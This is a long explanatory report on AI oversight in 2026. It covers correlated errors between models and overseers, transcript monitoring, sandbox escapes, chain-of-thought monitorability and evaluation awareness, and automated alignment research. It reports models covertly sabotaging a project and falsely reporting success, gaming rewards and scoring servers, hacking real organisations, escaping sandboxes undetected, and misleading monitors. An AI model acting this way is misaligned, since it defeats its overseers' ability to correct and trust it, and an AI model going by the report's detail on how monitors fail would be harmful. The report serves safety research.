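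A teacher with a strong preference may pass on little of it. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on artificial documents to make them favor bears. Teachers trained on documents that began with the statements about bears were about as biased as those trained on documents that ended with them, but passed on much less of the bias. An overseer who measures only the teacher's preference can therefore misjudge the risk to its students. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model also passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. A weak predecessor might affect a stronger successor in the same way.

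Two methods try to block the transfer without a filter. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) limits how far training can move the student's internal activity along the direction associated with a trait. This suppressed transfer and preserved task performance, but it requires knowing which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces STIFLE, which can identify and block a trait nobody named in advance. The experiments used a single model, and the method assumes that the teacher expresses the trait consistently across tasks, which may not hold for a backdoor that changes the model's behaviour only in response to a secret phrase.

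### Errors in common

Two models can share faults even if neither taught the other, for example because they learned from similar text. This limits how well one can oversee the other. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 100 wrong. One oversees the other by comparing their answers, so it notices an error only when its own answer is right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the questions, so the overseer misses 10 of the other model's 100 errors.

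If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share of questions on which both are wrong is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9) × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%.

The overseer now misses 55 of the 100 errors, although neither model has become less accurate.

A stronger overseer helps, but a less accurate one can catch more wrong answers if its errors are independent of the model's. The next table applies the same calculation to four overseers of the model that gets 100 answers wrong.

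| Overseer (illustrative) | Its own error rate | Correlation | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent | 10% | 0 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Equally accurate, similar | 10% | 0.5 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| More accurate, similar | 5% | 0.5 | 62 | 38 | 12 |
| Less accurate, independent | 20% | 0 | 80 | 20 | 180 |

The less accurate overseer misses about half as many errors as the more accurate one, but it also rejects 180 correct answers instead of 12. Someone has to resolve those disagreements, which is practical only if it takes little effort to find out which side is right.

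Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar real models' errors are. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so simple agreement is misleading. An earlier measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here the models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, they are both right on 85.5% of questions and both wrong on 5.5%, for an observed agreement of 91%. Independent models would agree on 82%, so k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

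Goel and colleagues refined this measure for multiple-choice questions. Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so two models that split their probability almost evenly between the same options count as similar even if their first choices differ. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would.

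### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 other models' written answers to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation could arise because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble capable judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained statistically significant for all nine.

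One of the judges, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, marked as correct 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model made by Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The judge therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order, even though it was much larger than the small Qwen model.

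This is a problem for a developer whose strongest model both teaches and checks its smaller ones. If the teacher misclassifies a certain kind of insecure code as secure, distillation can pass that error to every student. When the teacher later reviews the students' code, it will tend to approve the same mistake. Agreement among the students adds little evidence that the code is secure, since they all learned from the same teacher, and a similar problem arises when copies of one model do safety research. The teacher can still correct mistakes that the students didn't inherit from it, which may be most of their mistakes.

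*DeepSeek-V4* links worker and judge even more closely. For tasks whose results are hard to check, the model in training also grades the answers against written criteria. Its developers report that this makes the scoring highly robust and requires few human annotations. Judging can be easier than answering, but a model that misunderstands the criteria may make the same mistake in both roles.

### Overseers from other families

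An obvious remedy is to use an overseer from another developer. Subliminal transfer is usually weaker between different models, and an outside model may make different mistakes. Such differences also help when the overseer is weaker. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment of Burns and colleagues with 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, and found that students gained more from teachers whose errors were less like their own. Students trained on weak labels correctly answered 42% of the questions that the weak teacher got right and the strong ceiling model got wrong. The teachers had therefore passed on some knowledge that the students lacked, as well as drawing out what they already knew.

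Outside teachers can also make training harder. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a teacher with better test scores can fail if it reasons too differently from the student. But a teacher that learned from the same data by the same method as the student has little new to pass on. In *MOPD* (2026), training was smooth with a teacher derived from the same model as the student. With a larger Qwen3 model as the outside teacher, training became increasingly unstable, and one version collapsed at around step 18. The student was also a Qwen3 model, so a teacher from another company might be an even worse match. On-policy distillation also compares probabilities token by token, which is difficult if the two models divide text into tokens differently.

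These difficulties concern training, whereas a judge only needs to read the student's answers. A developer could therefore use a related model as the teacher and an unrelated one as the auditor. The developer would have to give a competitor's model access to an unreleased system, or use an open model that may be less capable. It would also have to test the teacher and the auditor on questions with known answers to check that they make different mistakes.

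That independence may be harder to find as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar errors. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty did not seem to explain it. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the tests were all multiple-choice, so the result may not hold for the long tasks that newer models do. If it does, a developer that replaces its outside auditor with a more capable one could lose some of the independence it wanted.

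## 2026: what stronger reviewers caught and missed

An overseer that makes different mistakes from the model it reviews still needs evidence. For AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, the evidence is usually a transcript of what the agent read, wrote and did. Any reviewer able to recognise a bug or a wrong step in an argument can see it there. Cheating on a test is harder to spot because the result looks like success. Reckless actions appear in the transcript, but the reviewer has to know what the agent had permission to do. Deception shows only if the agent writes it into its reasoning, and an aim that never affects the runs under review doesn't show up in their transcripts.

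Greater ability should therefore help a reviewer most in finding bugs and least in detecting hidden aims. In 2026, after several models broke into real computer systems during tests, developers searched huge numbers of old transcripts. They found problems they had missed, some because nobody had read the transcript and others because the reader had believed the model's excuse.

### Errors and gamed tests

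Developers already use models to look for plain mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated reviewers check changes to the company's infrastructure code before the changes take effect. They also inspect its training environments, each of which consists of a practice task and a means of scoring attempts at it. In spring 2026, the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use, for problems ranging from broken tasks to scoring that a model could cheat. In some cases, automated monitors had correctly flagged a faulty environment but human reviewers had dismissed the warning as a false alarm, so models trained in it for longer than they should have.

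Researchers call cheating of this kind reward hacking. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, cites earlier work in which monitors caught reward hacking during training by reading the model's reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

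The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, built its own monitor for cheating and checked it against examples that people had identified. The monitor may miss some cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds.

Some cheating is hard to see because the model gives a false account of its work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and an automated grader marked some of its solutions as cheating. After skimming them, peralice suspected that the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that Fable had described its solutions with numbers that differed from the ones in its code. Comparing the descriptions with the code was enough to catch this, but the model's honest tone almost persuaded peralice to skip that step. The tests took a couple of days, and peralice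 calls the results very tentative.

### How one model audits another

A review of ordinary work can find only what the model happened to do. Automated auditing instead tries to provoke bad behaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, in the following way:

1. The researchers wrote a scenario in which a model might plausibly do harm, and chose a target, the model under test.
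2. A second model, the auditor, staged the scenario. It wrote the messages from colleagues and made up the results of the target's actions.
3. The target worked through the task while the auditor responded to each move.
4. A third model, the judge, read the finished transcript and put it in a category, such as compliance or covert sabotage.
5. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times for each target to estimate how often the behaviour occurred.

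In one scenario, the target was the main research agent on a project to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The target had objected, and the project's leader had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. In one of those 11 runs, it made the training job run without the intended change and then reported success. It admitted this when the auditor, playing the project's leader, asked directly whether the run had used the approved files.

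Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, and it did so once. But a model that sabotages 14% of such projects would still have about a 5% chance of sabotaging none in 20 runs. Many models also interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, overrode the team in 13 runs and told them so.

The researchers developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might have behaved worse in a version tailored to them. GPT-5.5 was both the judge and one of the targets, so it may have shared the target's errors when it judged its own transcripts.

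The judge can also see what a target did without learning why. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. It never wrote that it was concealing fraud. In a similar run, it recognised that the figures would mislead investors and refused to send them. The model could notice the problem, but the first transcript does not show whether it overlooked the fraud or ignored it. A developer needs to know which, because the two faults need different fixes.

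### Audits before and after an incident

In 2025, models in simulated scenarios blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests. After incidents with its own models in 2026, Anthropic built new audits around similar situations. One was a hacking exercise with no solution inside its permitted scope. Others were coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

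| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models' ranking depends heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it did serious harm in a third of the hacking exercises. The absolute rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests.

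Anthropic also scored its models from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, such as explaining away evidence that a target was real. Models from the Claude 4 series of 2025 up to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were below 2. Mythos 5 reasoned with less bias than Opus 4.6 by this measure, but it was almost four times as likely to do serious harm in the hacking exercise. A developer relying only on the reasoning score would have thought Mythos 5 was the safer of the two.

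The audits that Anthropic ran before releasing Mythos 5 did not reveal misalignment this severe. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, only one of which had practised on impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse in the audits, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now considers the decision a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 less aligned. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. A more capable auditor might have thought of one, but nobody has tested that.

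### Two searches and a missed incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began to check whether Claude had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, the company had found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, the model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but an error had left the connection open, and the model broke into a real organisation's systems while trying to complete its exercise. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

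Until then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact. The six runs were among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them, however capable the reviewer.

The July search was incomplete too. Anthropic relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and they contained a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's systems. It had first tried to abandon its task, but a fault in the test software prevented this.

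Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but four known cases are too few to measure how many the search would miss. A search that missed a quarter of such incidents would still have a 32% chance of finding all four, assuming each was equally easy to find. The search also targeted internet access, so a transcript that showed dishonesty but no sign of a connection could have been among the 472 million that Claude did not review.

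Meanwhile, UK AISI had found an incident in its own tests, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

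A weak model's actions can also go unnoticed when much stronger models are available to review them. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by its models on real websites. In one case from July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". Anthropic had far more capable models throughout that time, so a lack of capable reviewers can't explain the delay.

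### A monitor that believed the excuse

Anthropic did not say which model ran the July search, and it identified the reviewer of the 9.2 million transcripts only as "Claude", so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers were stronger than the models they reviewed. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically have one frontier agent monitor another, which suggests a fairly small gap in ability.

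For one experiment, however, the reviewer is known. Anthropic took a monitor that it used elsewhere in the company, Claude Opus 4.8 with instructions to look for sabotage, and tested whether it would have caught the first three incidents. The results differed greatly between the models involved:

- With Opus 4.7, its immediate predecessor, the monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack.
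- With Mythos 5, it flagged only about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and this persuaded the monitor that the actions were permissible. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.
- With an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5, the monitor would have caught the incident, but probably only because the model eventually recognised and wrote down the harm it had done.

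When Anthropic hid Mythos 5's reasoning, the Opus 4.8 monitor could recognise the harm from the actions and did about as well as it had with Opus 4.7. The results therefore don't clearly show the value of a stronger overseer, even though Opus 4.8 was stronger than Opus 4.7 and probably weaker than Mythos 5. Always hiding the reasoning would be a poor solution, though, because the monitor needed the research model's reasoning to catch that incident. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate whatever either version flags, but this would cost about twice as much and produce more false alarms.

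People had also accepted the model's account. In July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because Claude had written that it was in a simulation. By September, the company had withdrawn that conclusion and conceded that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements.

Mythos 5 judged the evidence much better when it saw it fresh. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies answered "real" for 79% of the results. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after about one in every hundred of its actions. The copies were as capable as the original, but they had not spent hours pursuing a plan that depended on the answer.

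Anthropic also replayed fixed transcripts to nine of its models, which is close to comparing different reviewers on the same evidence. At key points, it asked each model whether the reasoning so far had been biased and whether the systems were real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 admitted the bias almost every time. On its own transcript, Mythos 5 admitted it only about 23% of the time, while the older Opus 4.6 did so nearly every time. Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the nine, was best at recognising that the systems were real, doing so about 65% and 79% of the time on the two transcripts where this was difficult. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were worst, at between 0% and 22%.

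The strongest model therefore did best, but among the others, ability poorly predicted performance. The result may help explain why Opus 4.8 was such a credulous monitor, since it tended to misread the situation in the same way as Mythos 5. However, each model answered as if the transcript were its own, so the test measured how candid it was about actions that appeared to be its own, as well as how well it reviewed.

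Other safeguards would have worked better. The filters Anthropic puts on its released models to prevent hacking would have stopped all three incidents, but the tests ran without them because the filters also block legitimate hacking exercises. Monitors the company built afterwards to stop sandbox escapes catch these actions reliably. A general safeguard in its coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked much like an ordinary exercise.

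### Reasoning that is harder to read

An overseer can question a model's written reasoning even when it is misleading. Developers have relied on this reasoning because, if training rewards only the outcome and never judges the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, called monitoring such reasoning a unique opportunity for safety, but acknowledged that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed.

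In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning.

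Measurements published three months later support the second and third reasons. UK AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out any steps. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. A model that solves a problem this way leaves no record of its reasoning for a monitor to read. The institute also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to omit content, this test does not show how often they do so unprompted.

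A model's design and mistakes in its training can both add to the difficulty. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language, which saves computing power but leaves less for people to read. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, which it tries hard to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

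An overseer can instead ignore the reasoning and watch only the actions, as in the test that caught Mythos 5 when its reasoning was removed, but this also has limits. In another UK AISI test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

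In May 2026, Jordan Taylor, who works on these questions at the institute, said oversight was "pretty decent" for now but rested on foundations that were likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of those foundations were weakening, some faster than expected.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that success depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a smarter monitor could recover some of the monitorability being lost. A monitor could also use signals from inside the model. One tool turns a model's internal activity into sentences. Anthropic applied it to 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had written that its environment was simulated. In 44 of them, the output suggested that the model was registering the environment as real. Such tools can produce made-up explanations, and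 Anthropic regards the finding as only weak evidence. Pachocki nevertheless hopes to combine the two approaches, and expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress.

### Models that suspect a test

An audit is informative only if the model behaves the same way during the audit as it would elsewhere. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs, more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. This difference is far too small to show that the suspicion changed its behaviour.

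A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from an investigation that looked inside Anthropic's models during audits. A judge concluded that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that these figures don't show whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. In a test by UK AISI, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

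An experiment by peralice gives some support to the fear that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the cheating rate of the previous model, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). They compared how agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. The gap was widest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose raised its score substantially, and telling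 it a wrong one lowered it.

The two results are consistent if a model's behaviour depends mainly on what it thinks the test is measuring. The line that peralice added revealed both that the scenario was a test and what the test was for. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of hacking skill may take more risks than it would in real use, and one that guesses correctly may take fewer. An auditor therefore has to consider what the target thinks is being tested, which is harder when the target is more capable than the auditor. A stronger auditor might write more convincing scenarios, but Anthropic reports that its auditor's simulated messages can still read as if a language model had written them.

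### The price of the strongest reviewer

The best available reviewer will usually be the developer's newest and most capable model. If that model cost 50 cents per transcript (an invented figure), reading all 481 million transcripts would cost about $240 million, while reading only the 9.2 million that the initial scan escalated would cost $4.6 million. A cheap filter makes the search affordable, but the strong reviewer never reads the transcripts that the filter discards.

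The strongest reviewer also becomes available late. Mythos 5.1 was much better than Opus 4.8 at recognising what had gone wrong in Mythos 5's run, but only in a replay after the damage was done. By the time Anthropic discovered the January incident, it had already trained several later models. If an unreliable model helps to build its own successor, the successor is the first stronger model that can review that work, but the work may already have affected it.

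A developer may also have to keep its best reviewer out of training, because models could learn to avoid whatever it detects. Anthropic built a special version of its sandbox monitor for training environments to reduce this risk. If a developer instead reserves its strongest model for checking finished models, it gives up a better source of training rewards, as well as some of the research the model could have done and the customers it could have served.

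Some developers may also keep their strongest models internal because of safety concerns. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

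An unreleased model of this kind would have more time to review other models, and its developer could keep it away from customers while it did so. But a reviewer needs access to the transcripts, code and training records of everything it checks. If the model is hard to control, the developer would be giving it that access with only people and weaker models available to review its verdicts.

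## 2026: models help to align their successors

Anthropic and OpenAI already use their models to do much of the work of building the next ones. Some of that work is alignment research, in which one model looks for ways to make another behave well. In 2026, Anthropic tested its models on alignment problems where success is easy to measure, and they did well. People disagree about whether this justifies letting each generation align the next, because success is hard to measure in much of alignment research.

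### How much of the research models do

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic measures AI involvement on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from none to full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that one level below full autonomy, the AI completes most of a task from general instructions and people only supervise. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it.

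Anthropic based these estimates on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level, so the figures depend on Claude's judgement of its own work. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

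OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rates also varied with the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

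OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. High-level planning was a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, but running time is a poor measure of progress. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster but, as of August, not twice as fast.

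Humans may not keep their lead in judgement for long. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

Automated systems also do most of the monitoring. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a live monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Other monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged.

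### Agents look for a better way to supervise

Burns and colleagues had left weak-to-strong supervision unsolved, especially for reward models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The student had to learn which of two chat replies people preferred, using only the teacher's labels. The agents' goal was to bring the performance gap recovered (PGR) as close to 1 as possible.

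Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent had its own isolated computing environment, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and a server that scored its predictions. The agents had no access to the true labels. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training examples. When the researchers left these suggestions out, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human baseline. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow. Without one, they tested ideas with experiments that needed little compute before committing to a full training run.

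### A method the agents found

One of the agents' methods, EM posterior, had a PGR of 0.78. It treats the teacher as an unreliable witness and estimates how far to trust it on each example:

1. Before any training, the student compares the two replies several times, with different instructions and with the replies in both orders. This gives a first estimate of which reply is better.
2. The method records how confident the teacher was, how strongly and consistently the student preferred one reply, and whether the two models agreed.
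3. It uses this information to estimate how often the teacher is wrong on examples of each kind. Without true labels, it has to choose the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
4. It combines the student's first estimate with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule, which gives the label more influence where the teacher seems reliable.
5. The student trains on the resulting probabilities. The method then uses the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates and update the labels. It does two rounds of this.

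Suppose the student's first estimate gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. On examples of this kind, the teacher chooses B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The odds in favour of A are 0.7 × 0.4 to 0.3 × 0.6, so A still has a 61% chance of being better. If the teacher were more reliable, choosing B 90% of the time when B is better and 10% of the time when A is better, A's chance would fall to 21%.

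The auxiliary confidence loss of 2023 gave the student's own answer the same weight on every question. EM posterior adjusts the weight for each example, but it requires the student's own answers to already be useful.

Another method kept only the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fitted the student's internal representations, and had a PGR of 0.75. One sign of a good fit was that similar examples had the same label. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan similarly argue that a student can correct a wrong label if neighbouring examples have the right ones. The researchers called this method "alien", although they could still understand what it did.

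### Transfer, and attempts to game the score

The researchers then applied the agents' best method from the chat task to two other tasks, judging whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct. Anthropic reports a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still twice the human baseline. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgement before training, which was much poorer for code.

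EM posterior ran into a similar difficulty on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, where the improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. The untrained model had only weak preferences between the replies, so the method had little basis for correcting the labels. The researchers had asked the model only for a one-letter answer, and they suspect that letting it reason first might work better.

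The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests to find out which ones worked. They also worked out which programs came from the same model, and which models made more mistakes.
- Some trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the copy that happened to score best, and used it to train the next one.
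- Some extracted true labels from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time. If the score rose, the new answer was right.

The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating. But even an agent that didn't cheat could submit any number of times and keep whatever scored well, so 0.97 is probably too high. The result on mathematics is better evidence, because the agents had developed the method on chat replies.

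### Repairing ten alignment failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten faults in models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one high-end chip. The agents could not train the small model to imitate them or any other stronger model, so most methods trained it on its own outputs.

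The researchers made the score hard to game. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and an agent's score was the geometric mean of the improvements on them. A method that closed half the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks but made no progress on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know that a further benchmark existed.

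The top method for every fault improved on the original model on that hidden benchmark. The methods also reduced the faults in almost all the open-ended audits, in which another model invented new scenarios. For the final tests on larger models, the researchers chose whichever leading method did best on the hidden benchmark. The deception method worked on a model 4.5 times as large as the one the agents had used, and the other methods worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

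The methods may have harmed the models' general abilities more than the headline result suggests. The researchers rejected any method that clearly did so, but their samples were so small that they could usually detect only drops of at least 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten final models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults those researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

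Monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent retrained the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, the agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these attempts. But Opus 4.8 did the research, checked the code and reviewed the suspicious transcripts, so it may have overlooked tricks that a different model would notice.

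### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

In most of these experiments, a strong model repaired a much weaker one. Recursive self-improvement requires weaker models to align stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was slightly weaker, scoring 156 against 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. It could create training data but not change the training method.

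In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets. The best contained only about 2,400 examples and gave the early version an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%.

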